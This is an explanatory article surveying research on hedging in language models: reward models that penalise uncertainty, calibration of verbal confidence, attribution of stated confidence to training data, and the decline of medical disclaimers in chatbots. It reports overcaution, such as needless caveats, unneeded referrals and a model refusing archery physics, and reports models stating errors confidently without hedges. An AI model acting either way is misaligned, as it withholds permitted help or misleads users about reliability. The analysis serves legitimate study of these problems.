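A reward model should always score a correct answer above an incorrect one, and a hedge should lower the score only when the answer is right. But the five reward models chose the correct answer over a plain incorrect one much less often when the correct answer included the hedge. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy they lost, before and after a correction.

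| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the hedge | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The OpenAssistant model has the smallest loss, partly because it was already poor at these questions. Skywork's Llama model, which led a standard ranking of reward models at the time, scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one on only 46% of general-knowledge questions. It penalised the hedge whether or not it could identify the correct answer, scoring the plain version of that answer above the hedged one in 99.7% of the cases it otherwise ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it got wrong.

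To make the correction, Fein and colleagues removed a direction from the reward model's activations. They found it the same way as the refusal direction, but by comparing hedged answers with plain ones. After this, Skywork's Llama model preferred the plain version 65% of the time when it ranked the answers correctly and 34% of the time when it didn't. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

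So the penalty is fairly separate from the rest of what these models have learned, and developers could remove it with little effort. But Fein and colleagues didn't train a chat model with a corrected reward model, so they can't tell how much more the chat model would hedge. They also built the correction from only one way of phrasing doubt.

Preference data can apparently teach a reward model to favour hedges as well as to penalise them, even if nobody intends it. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model trained on pairs whose preferred answers happened to be longer and to contain more hedges. The correlation between its preference for an answer and how many more hedges that answer contained rose from 0.07 before this training to 0.26 afterwards, though some of the increase may reflect length.

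### Cautious about harm, confident about facts

A chatbot can seem over-cautious and overconfident in the same answer. Suppose someone describes a mushroom and asks what it is, and the chatbot replies, "That's a chanterelle. Never eat a wild mushroom unless an expert has checked it." The second sentence is a caveat about danger, and it is equally good advice whether the identification has a 55% or a 99% chance of being right. A factual hedge, such as "That's probably a chanterelle, but it could be a poisonous jack-o'-lantern," is useful only if the model writes it when the identification is doubtful.

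Training affects warnings and factual hedges differently. Safety examples pair dangerous topics with warnings, and as the previous section described, the warnings can spread to harmless questions that sound similar. A model can learn to give these warnings from the topic alone, without estimating whether its answer is right. Such examples do little to teach factual hedges, which also make an answer look less competent to a rater who can't check it. Preference tuning can therefore remove "I think" from the first sentence about the mushroom and leave the reminder in the second.

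This explanation fits the separate findings, but none of these studies measured both habits in the same answers. A penalty on "I'm not entirely sure" is no evidence that reward models also penalise "ask an expert". The two habits can also be hard to tell apart. The second most frequent hedge that Zhou and colleagues found in chat models was "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which could also be the start of a refusal.

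An answer can be vague without expressing uncertainty. "Several edible species look like this", for example, is hard to prove wrong but expresses no doubt. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models favoured vague answers more than people did. A reward model that favours vagueness and penalises "I'm not sure" could teach a model to give noncommittal answers without indicating that they might be wrong.

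Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its answers and never declined to answer. Readers are likely to take an answer without hedges as confident. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people which answer openings they would rely on. The participants chose to rely on plain statements 86% of the time, almost as often as on expressions of certainty (89%), and on hedges less than 10% of the time.

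### How well current hedges track confidence

Preference tuning could make hedges rare but still leave them informative. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. It allowed for the possibility that a model uses "perhaps" differently from people but consistently.

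They measured a model's confidence in a sentence $s$ by sampling $K$ more answers to the same question and having another model check how many contradicted it:

$$\text{conf}(s) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of contradicting answers}}{K}.$$

The average confidence of all the sentences that contain a given phrase shows what that phrase means for the model. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its value is 0.7.

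These values were fairly stable within one dataset, where values from one part of the data differed from the model's confidence on the rest by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. When the values were applied to other datasets, the average error was 0.12 to 0.29, and GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A reader who learned how much confidence "I think" signals in GPT-5's answers on one subject could therefore be badly misled on another.

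Different phrases also tended to have similar values, and for most models the presence of a hedge was more informative than the choice of hedge. Most models ranked the phrases consistently across datasets only when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When they excluded it, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it didn't fall for Qwen3 1.7B.

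Liu and Cohan's prompt told the models to hedge when uncertain, so hedging may be less reliable without that instruction. Their measure also treats a model that makes the same mistake in every sample as fully confident, so a model whose hedges match its measured confidence can still state an error without warning the reader.

### Training for justified doubt

Training can teach a model when to hedge only if the reward depends on whether the answer is right. One possible scoring scheme comes from a game that Zhou and colleagues ran with human players, who gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they chose to look the answer up.

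Suppose that players always rely on plain statements and always look up hedged ones, and that the model's reward is the player's score. If the model is right with probability $p$, a plain statement earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average and a hedge earns 0, so the model should hedge when $p$ is below 50%. If a wrong answer lost four points instead of one, a plain statement would earn $5p - 4$ on average, and the model should hedge when $p$ is below 80%. An ordinary preference rating includes no such penalty unless the rater notices the error.

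The players came close to behaving this way. After 20 rounds with a simulated assistant whose hedges and strengtheners were accurate, they relied on 99% of its strengthened answers and about 1% of its hedged ones. Other players had an assistant that was sometimes falsely confident in the first 20 rounds and accurate afterwards. In the accurate rounds, they made the right choice 86% of the time, compared with 98% for players whose assistant had at first been too hesitant. Each group had about 25 players, so the exact figures are uncertain, but early false confidence seems to have harmed later choices more than early hesitancy did.

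Few researchers had trained models to express doubt in natural language by 2025. Ulmer and colleagues found that 78% of the work they surveyed relied on prompting, and that most methods expressed confidence as numbers rather than words. In the usual SFT approach, researchers estimate the model's confidence in each answer, add a phrase that conveys it, and train the model on the result. LACIE, a 2024 method, instead uses DPO with a second model as the listener. Its preference pairs take into account whether the answer was right and whether the listener accepted it.

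Rewarding accuracy can also cause too much hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to write image captions by having a judge compare the claims in them. A model can add "possibly" to everything to try to avoid errors. To prevent this, the method multiplies the reward by $e^{-0.1k}$, where $k$ is the number of hedges beyond an allowance that grows with the caption's length. Five extra hedges reduce the reward by 39%. But the method counts hedging words without checking whether the doubt was justified, so it could also discourage honest hedging about a blurred picture.

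Developers can correct hedges without retraining the model at all. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, estimate how confident an answer sounds, as a probability $\mu$, and adjust it with

$$\mu' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b)}},$$

where they fit $w$ and $b$ to answers already marked right or wrong. With invented values of $w = 0.6$ and $b = -0.8$, an answer that sounds 90% certain should sound only 63% certain. The method looks up phrases that convey about that much confidence, and another language model rewrites the answer with them.

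On five open models and three sets of questions, this improved the match between expressed confidence and accuracy by up to 58% when the new questions resembled those used for fitting. Language models, not people, judged how confident the phrases sounded, so human readers might see less improvement. The method also needs answers that someone can mark right or wrong, which are easy to find for trivia but much harder to find for open-ended advice.

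## Tracing a model's stated confidence to individual documents

Chat models can also state their confidence as a number, such as 0.95, if a user asks. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that Qwen3 4B was more overconfident in these numbers than in phrases such as "perhaps" or in its decisions not to answer. A model might base the number on training documents about the subject, or it might just copy how people write about confidence.

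Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to tell these apart with a method called TracVC. It finds training documents of both kinds and estimates which had more influence on the stated confidence. They traced only numerical confidence to documents, not verbal hedges. The two may depend on some of the same internal features, since changing the features for verbal uncertainty in Qwen3 4B also affected its numerical confidence.

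### Two searches for each question

The model first answers a question, such as "What genre is Foxy Brown?", and then responds to a second prompt by giving the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that its answer is correct. TracVC searches the training data for ten content examples, which share words with the question and answer, and ten confidence examples, which share words with the second prompt and the probability the model gave. Both searches use BM25, a standard formula that gives rare words more weight. Xia and colleagues searched pretraining and post-training data separately.

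The study tested 11 versions of four models on 4,817 questions from five collections. Three of the models were from the OLMo family, and the fourth was a Llama 3.1 8B with public post-training data.

### Comparing gradients

TracVC estimates influence by gradient similarity, which is simpler than an influence function because it ignores the curvature of the error. Suppose a model takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, on a document $d$. Its error on another text $z$ then changes by approximately

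$$\Delta L(z) \approx -\eta \, \nabla L(d) \cdot \nabla L(z).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and learning from $d$ makes $z$ more likely. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which sums these products over checkpoints saved during training.

Xia and colleagues use only the finished version of each model. They also divide by the lengths of the gradients, so that a document with an unusually large gradient doesn't dominate:

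$$\psi(d) = \frac{\nabla_w L(d) \cdot \nabla_w L(q,a,p,c)}{\lVert \nabla_w L(d) \rVert \, \lVert \nabla_w L(q,a,p,c) \rVert}.$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer, $p$ the prompt for a probability and $c$ the number the model gives. The gradients are taken with respect to $w$, the model's input embeddings, which represent each token as a list of numbers before the first layer.

With only one checkpoint, the score describes what the finished model would learn from a document now. The model may have learned something different from it earlier in training. A document can score highly even if the model never trained on it.

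### Content against confidence wording

For each question, Xia and colleagues compare every content example $t$ with every confidence example $f$, which gives 100 comparisons for each body of training data. They add up the results over all questions and calculate the content-over-confidence ratio:

$$\text{ccr} = \frac{\text{number of comparisons with } \psi(t) > \psi(f)}{\text{number of comparisons with } \psi(t) < \psi(f)}.$$

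Excluding ties, content examples win $\text{ccr}/(1+\text{ccr})$ of the comparisons, so a ratio of 0.78 means they win about 44%. The table gives the ratios for the final version of each OLMo model.

| Model | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Both | Comparisons won by content, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| Original OLMo 7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

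For OLMo 2 13B, the ratio was below 1 on all five sets of questions. Xia and colleagues conclude that this model may imitate the language of certainty without learning when certainty is justified.

That claim goes well beyond what a 44% share shows. Xia and colleagues found no significant correlation between the ratio and accuracy across the question sets, but they didn't check whether models with a low ratio are more overconfident. Content examples also may not teach a model when to be confident. A page about Foxy Brown can help a model answer the question, but it doesn't show how often the model gets such questions right. An example in which someone answers a question and honestly gives a probability of 0.6 might better teach a model when to be confident, and TracVC could well count it as a confidence example.

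The larger OLMo 2 model had the lower ratio, so size didn't make stated confidence depend more on content. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two also had different preference data.

### The single most influential document

For more than half of the questions, the highest-scoring document for OLMo 2 13B and the original OLMo 7B was a pretraining text about confidence. For OLMo 2 7B, the top documents were most often content examples. The result for the original OLMo 7B seems to conflict with its ratio of 1.16, which favours content.

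The most influential document can be about confidence even when the ratio favors content. Suppose three content examples score 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, and three confidence examples score 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01. The top document is about confidence, but content examples score higher in six of the nine pairwise comparisons and lower in three, for a ratio of 2. Xia and colleagues warn that relying only on the most influential examples can be misleading, and they designed the ratio to limit the effect of extreme scores.

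In OLMo 2 13B, content examples had higher scores on average, even though they lost most of the comparisons. A few content examples with high scores could produce that pattern. The ratio therefore doesn't settle whether this model relies more on content or on confidence wording, because the answer depends partly on how one summarises the scores.

*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) gives another reason to distrust top-ranked documents. Schoenegger and Roth tried to reconstruct the gradient of a test example from the gradients of ten training examples. The ten given the largest influence scores by two gradient-based methods did much worse than ten chosen at random. Earlier work had found that such methods often give high scores to the same few outliers, whatever the output. The ten examples that shared the most words with the test example did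 much better than random ones, which is a point in favour of TracVC's searches.

### Which documents the searches found

Searching by shared words can still miss the most influential documents. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 ways of scoring training examples. Word-overlap scores predicted which of two examples a gradient method would rank higher no more than about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. TracVC uses one kind of method to preselect examples for another, which Schoenegger and Roth advise against.

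For the OLMo 2 models, Xia and colleagues also searched mostly the wrong pretraining text. They used an existing index of a collection called Dolma 1.7, which makes up less than 3% of OLMo 2's pretraining mix. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), 3.71 trillion of the mix's 3.90 trillion tokens are web pages from a different collection, DCLM. The two collections may share many pages, but some of the supposed pretraining examples were probably never in OLMo 2's training data.

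This makes the pretraining ratios for both OLMo 2 models weak evidence about what they learned from pretraining. The contrast between the models doesn't depend on those ratios, because the post-training searches used the right data and gave 0.80 for the larger model and 1.72 for the smaller one.

Another limitation of the confidence search is that its prompt never changes, so the results can differ between questions only if the model gives a different number. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé report in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that Qwen3 32B used only eight different numbers on one dataset and gave exactly 95% more than half of the time. If an OLMo model also used eight numbers, the search would find at most 80 different confidence examples in each body of data, across thousands of questions. A few unusual documents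 could then affect the results on all five sets, which makes their agreement less impressive.

### What the score responds to

Xia and colleagues repeated the analysis without the stated number, comparing each document with the question, answer and prompt alone. The combined ratios were 0.75 for OLMo 2 13B, 1.41 for OLMo 2 7B and 1.17 for the original OLMo 7B, almost the same as before. They take this as a sign that the method is robust.

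Adding the model's confidence number hardly changes the result, which suggests that the score has little to do with the number. Without it, the score can only measure how a document would affect the likelihood of the question, answer and prompt. The prompt is 21 words long, while the question about Foxy Brown has five, so a document about probabilities and correct answers could score highly just because it makes the prompt more predictable. Measuring the error on the number alone would be a more direct test.

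Using the input embeddings probably makes this worse. A token's embedding affects the error on a text only if the token appears in it, so the product of two gradients is a sum over the tokens that both texts contain:

$$\nabla_w L(d) \cdot \nabla_w L(z) = \sum_{v \in d \cap z} g_v(d) \cdot g_v(z),$$

where $g_v$ is the gradient for the embedding of token $v$. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, proposed this approach. They point out that each $g_v$ also depends on the later layers, and so on the word's context. They tested it on text classifiers by deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining, and it did 4 to 10 times better than methods that used the last layer. Xia and colleagues retrained nothing, so they can't tell whether removing the confidence examples would change a model's stated confidence.

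The method may also work less well on text that a model writes itself. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) paraphrased training examples for a small OLMo model and used gradients to pick the original from five candidates. Embedding gradients picked correctly 99% of the time. When only the request was paraphrased and the model wrote a new answer, they picked correctly 23% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. The original example may not have been the main influence on the new answer, so this isn't necessarily a failure of the method. But a model also writes its stated confidence itself, and the test gives little reason to trust the method's rankings for such text.

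Gradient similarity can also reflect an answer's format more than its subject. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, put questions from five benchmarks into seven answer formats, including true or false and multiple choice. After a correction for noise, the cosine similarity between gradients was about 0.4 for examples from different benchmarks in the same format, and about 0 for examples from the same benchmark in different kinds of format. This pattern held in OLMo models from early pretraining through post-training.

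Confidence examples might therefore score highly because they contain a similar request and a number, whether or not the model learned its confidence from them. Kim and colleagues left out the embeddings, so their figures may not apply directly to TracVC. Format also can't explain everything, since the same method gave opposite results for the two OLMo 2 models.

### Changes during post-training

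Xia and colleagues also compared versions of each model from different stages of post-training. DPO or the reinforcement learning that followed raised the ratio for the original OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but not for the two OLMo 2 models. These stages rarely moved a ratio from one side of 1 to the other, so Xia and colleagues suggest that pretraining may determine whether content or confidence wording has more influence.

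But every version they tested had already gone through SFT, which could equally have determined it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) calls a comparison that includes pretrained checkpoints a natural next step for studying stated confidence.

The searches also covered more data at each successive stage. For an SFT model they covered only SFT examples, while for a DPO model they also covered preference data. A ratio could therefore change because the search found new documents, even if the model's response to the old ones stayed the same. Scoring one fixed set of documents at every checkpoint would avoid this.

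### Evidence that the number depends on the answer

Experiments on models' activations give better evidence about whether stated confidence is mere imitation. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) took Gemma 3 27B's activations at the line break after an answer the model had rated with low confidence. They inserted these activations at the same place after a different answer, which the model had rated with high confidence. Its stated confidence in that answer fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The reverse swap raised its stated confidence.

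The activations also explained differences in stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's tokens did not. So Gemma's stated confidence seems to depend on an internal assessment of the answer. OLMo 2 13B might work differently, but Xia and colleagues' results don't rule out the same mechanism. A model could learn from confidence texts how to state a probability, but still choose the number by assessing its own answer.

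*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) supports this division. It reports that a model trained to state its confidence more accurately gave low confidence for most of its errors. The pretrained model already had the underlying signal, and the training mainly improved how the model put it into words. For stated confidence, later training may therefore elicit an assessment that the model had already learned in pretraining.

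## The disappearance of medical disclaimers from chatbot answers

Chatbots have almost stopped including medical disclaimers such as "I'm not a doctor" in their answers. Unlike a model's confidence, which should depend on the answer, this disclaimer is equally true of every answer a chatbot gives. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released over four years on 500 medical questions. The one model from 2022 included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers, while the models from 2025 averaged 0.97%.

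Health websites kept their disclaimers over these four years. If chat models simply reproduced the web text they were trained on, the rate should have stayed about the same, so the fall suggests that later training or product decisions were responsible. The comparison is imperfect because successive models differ in much more than their fine-tuning.

### What the study counted

The questions came from popular Google searches and from symptom checkers such as WebMD's, with 100 on each of five subjects: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. Sharma and colleagues also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, with questions like "What does my mammogram mean?" They sent each item to the models three times between February and April 2025, through the APIs that programmers use.

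The years in the results are the models' release years. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model for 2022, and OpenAI had since updated it, so its 26.3% may not match what the first ChatGPT users saw.

A statement counted as a disclaimer only if it made clear that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" didn't count. For each model with a published individual rate, the table gives the share of answers to the written questions that contained a disclaimer.

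| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 26.3% | GPT-4: 16.5%; GPT-4 Turbo: 14.7% | – | GPT-4.5: 0% |
| xAI | – | Grok Beta: 6% | – | Grok 3: 0% |
| Google | – | – | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 2.1% |
| Anthropic | – | – | Claude 3 Opus: 7.3%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 2.5% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 1.8% |

Sharma and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results and found that disclaimers fell by 8.1 percentage points a year. But the line is based on only four yearly averages, and the 2024 average of 7.5% comes mostly from one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the nine models from that year are weighted equally, as those from 2023 and 2025 evidently are, the other eight averaged only about 1.3%. Disclaimers had therefore nearly disappeared from those eight models by 2024, a more abrupt decline than a straight line suggests.

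GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health, 27.3% of those about symptoms and treatment, and 0.3% of those about drug safety. Websites about medicines are full of notices, and a mistake about a drug interaction can be deadly, so a model copying the web would probably have added disclaimers to answers about drug safety too. The pattern looks more like the result of training aimed at emotionally sensitive subjects. Sharma and colleagues similarly suggest that company policies may prioritize subjects like mental health.

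For medical images, the paper reports that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit the paper's own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which still added disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging the four 2025 models equally gives about 10%. The overall figure is therefore misleading, although the fall is real for the other three models, which hardly ever added a disclaimer.

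### Models still send people to the doctor

Grok 3 produced no disclaimers in that study. But *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) found that 89% of its answers told the patient to see a professional, sometimes urgently. The paper tested Grok 3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 on 227 messages that patients had sent to online doctors. Across the four models, 97% of the 908 answers contained some advice to consult a professional, even if only "if the pain gets worse".

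Most of the gap between the two studies comes from how they define a disclaimer. Reis and colleagues rated each answer on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer to an urgent referral, and recorded only the highest level it reached. An answer with both "I'm not a doctor" and "see your GP" therefore counted as a referral, so the study can't show how often answers included the first statement. The questions differed too. In the Reis study, patients described undiagnosed symptoms and asked for help, which calls for a referral more often than a typical web search does.

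The models recommended immediate care more often when the symptoms sounded dangerous. A doctor and a psychologist had judged about a third of the cases suitable for self-care or a later check-up, but three of the four models usually told those patients to see a professional. Models can evidently stop giving medical disclaimers and still give many unneeded medical caveats.

*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) also measured disclaimers, using questions about low back pain. Chatbots included health disclaimers in 82.8% of their answers to written questions but in only 28% of tasks with images. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the rates were 100% and 0%. Each chatbot had only five image tasks, so the individual rates are rough, but the lower rate for images is worrying. In the earlier models that Sharma and colleagues tested, disclaimers tended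 to be more common for images than for written questions.

### Testing the explanations

Sharma and colleagues can't say what caused the fall in disclaimers, because the companies don't publish how their safety features work, but some explanations fit the results better than others.

New system prompts in ChatGPT are unlikely to explain a fall in disclaimers measured through the API, because API users normally get the model without the chat product's system prompt. Such changes could easily alter how often ChatGPT itself adds a disclaimer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a system prompt change from January 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational.

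Companies have also moved disclaimers from the answer to the page around it. Many chat products display a standing notice that AI can make mistakes, and Google says that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, tell people when to seek expert advice. Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google plays these warnings down. A notice on a web page can't remove a disclaimer from an API answer, but it could give a company a reason to train the model to omit it.

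A change in the pretraining data is harder to rule out, because nobody outside the AI companies knows what text they filtered out. Developers might have started to remove more website footers, or more text by earlier chatbots, which often included the phrase "As an AI language model". Without such filtering, the growing amount of chatbot text on the web should have made disclaimers more common.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from three versions of GPT-4o released in 2024. The May version added a disclaimer to 11.7% of its answers about mammograms, the August version to 1.7% and the November version to none. Rates for X-rays and skin images fell similarly. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed between the versions, but it is unlikely to have repeated pretraining every three months, so changes in post-training are the more natural explanation.

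Chatbots in ordinary use also seem to change faster than pretraining would allow. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026) asked four of them for homeopathic remedies and often got disclaimers and refusals. The refusals clustered by date and by chatbot, which the study attributes to changes to the chatbots rather than to the health complaints. New system prompts could have caused those clusters just as easily as new training.

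Among the models that Sharma and colleagues tested on images, those that diagnosed more accurately used fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. This may be because better models need fewer disclaimers, but newer models also tend to be more accurate, so anything else that changed over time could produce the same correlation. If better models had only become more selective, they should have kept the disclaimer for the most serious cases. GPT-4 Turbo included it in 52% of its answers about the mammograms most suggestive of cancer, compared with 34% for mammograms overall, but GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 didn't use it for any image.

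Part of the fall may be due to fewer refusals. The researchers searched for phrases such as "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice", which often introduce a refusal. An early model that declined to interpret an X-ray would have counted as giving a disclaimer, while a later model that answered would not. Since the study doesn't count refusals separately, the size of this effect is unknown.

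Later training remains the most likely cause, but the removal of disclaimers needn't have been deliberate. Preference tuning would remove them if raters, or a reward model, slightly preferred answers that came straight to the point. Going from 26.3% to 0.97% changes the log-odds of a disclaimer from −1.03 to −4.63. Under Li and Liu's formula, answers with a disclaimer would therefore have to score only 3.6β lower than answers without one, which is a smaller difference than it takes to raise a caveat from 1% of answers to 50%.

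### What developers have written about caveats

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) says the typical faults of an over-cautious assistant include adding needless caveats and moralising when nobody asked.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists among its aims being useful, preventing serious harm, and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm, and it acknowledges that these can conflict. A medical disclaimer helps protect the company legally but makes the answer somewhat less useful. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version included the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which covers fields such as medicine and law. A model could follow that rule by explaining what a blood test measures and leaving the diagnosis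 to a doctor, whether or not it also states that it isn't a doctor.

In later revisions, OpenAI has asked for more caution in some places. In December 2025, it added principles for teenage users, under which the model should make clear that AI can't replace real-world care. In August 2026, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

For everyday answers, however, OpenAI has reduced its models' caveats. Its *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announces "fewer disclaimers" in a heading and says users found the previous model overly cautious or preachy. It prints both models' replies to a request for help calculating trajectories for long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant first said that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target, then offered the physics in a "safe" form. GPT-5.3 Instant asked about the bow, the arrow and the wind, and started calculating.

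The new reply still included a caveat. After calculating a maximum range of 845 metres without air resistance, it added that real arrows reach only 200 to 350 metres. Without this qualification of the answer, a reader would get the distance badly wrong, whereas the old preamble was about the model's own limits. OpenAI gives no figures for how often each kind of caveat appears, and one chosen example can't show whether the update reliably distinguishes between them.

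None of this explains the earlier fall very well. GPT-5.3 Instant came out a year after Sharma and colleagues ran their tests. OpenAI published the first version of the Model Spec in 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo already used fewer disclaimers than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The companies may have had similar internal rules before then, or may have written down a preference the models had already learned from users' ratings.

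### From a written rule to a trained habit

A model doesn't follow a rule just because its developer has published it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec partly a description and partly a target. OpenAI trains models towards it and then evaluates how well they follow it. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), published the same day, presents a set of tests for that evaluation. Anthropic likewise says that its constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour during training, but that Claude's answers may not always live up to it.

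Developers could use a rule against needless caveats in training in several ways. They could have people or a model write SFT answers that follow it. They could also train the model on the text of the rule and discussions of it, so that it learns how it is supposed to behave. Or they could use the rule to grade answers. Suppose a model writes two replies to a runner with a sore knee, identical except that one ends with "I'm not a medical professional". A grader with the rule in its prompt ranks the shorter reply higher, and developers use the pair for preference tuning.

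The third method depends heavily on the grader, which has to decide which caveats are needless. The same rule would remove "see a doctor if the knee locks" if the grader classed that advice as obvious. A grader that mostly looked for stock phrases could remove the disclaimer but miss a vague paragraph about everyone's body being different.

The companies don't disclose how many training examples concern caveats, how much weight their reward models give caveats, or at which stage of training the rules have the most effect. They also don't publish versions of a model trained with and without a particular rule, which would allow a direct test of the rule's effect. Outsiders can compare a rule's wording with the finished model's behaviour, but a match doesn't show that the rule caused the behaviour.

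### Whether users are worse off

Sharma and colleagues want medical disclaimers to be compulsory and to vary with the seriousness of the question. They worry that people will mistake a fluent answer for one a clinician has approved. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who found that people generally trust AI too much on health questions. Pataranutaporn suspects a commercial motive for dropping the disclaimers, since people who worry less about false medical advice will use the product more.

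Some people accept wrong medical advice from chatbots, at least in surveys. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short exchanges about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Five contained advice the researchers labelled inaccurate. The share of participants who accepted it ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for a headache with disturbed vision, which the chatbot had blamed on eye strain or dehydration.

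It's less clear that a disclaimer would have helped. In the seven exchanges that had one, between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion. The low was for accurate advice about a rash, and the high was for an answer that called heartburn "never dangerous" and then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. Three-quarters of participants had recognised the heartburn advice as wrong, so they probably wanted a second opinion because of the advice rather than the disclaimer.

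Denecke and Gabarron's survey can't measure the effect of disclaimers because people didn't see the same answer with and without one, and the disclaimers' wording varied. Tentative phrasing made little difference to how confident the chatbot seemed, which seems at odds with the earlier finding that people seldom rely on hedged answers. But the tentative and confident answers also gave different advice, so the survey can't isolate the effect of phrasing either.

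*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) reports a better-designed experiment that found a benefit. Participants asked voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa about medical problems known to draw harmful recommendations, and the researchers added a disclaimer to some of the responses at random. Reis and colleagues report that participants who heard the disclaimer were significantly more likely to say they would contact a health professional. Reis and colleagues also cite newer work in which disclaimers alone had little effect on what users thought or did.

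The wording in the 2021 experiment told people not to act on the advice without first talking to a physician. Sharma and colleagues wouldn't have counted advice to consult a physician as a disclaimer, and current models still give it often. The experiment is therefore good evidence for keeping referrals, but weak evidence that people lost much protection when chatbots stopped writing "I'm not a doctor".

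A disclaimer that appears whether or not an answer is dangerous can't help readers decide which answers to check, so they have little reason to keep reading it. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) tested the two models on ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, it found almost no correlation between how often the answers to a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

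Referrals can have the same fault. Reis and colleagues point out that sending people to a doctor for minor complaints could add to the load on health services, and the models were worst at withholding referrals in those cases. For a patient with a mild rash, "see a doctor" may be more of a burden than "I'm not a doctor", which takes only a second to read. But for a patient with chest pain, a prompt referral could save a life, so a developer who trains a model to give fewer caveats needs to measure minor and urgent cases separately.

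## Putting refusals and warnings into pretraining text

Academic researchers have made pairs of models that differ only in one part of their pretraining text, while chatbot companies don't release pairs that isolate any part of training this way. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained some small models on ordinary web text and others on text they had filled with warnings, refusals and moral lessons. All the models had 1.7 billion parameters and went through almost the same fine-tuning afterwards, so differences in their behaviour should mostly come from pretraining.

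### Rewriting the harmful parts of the web

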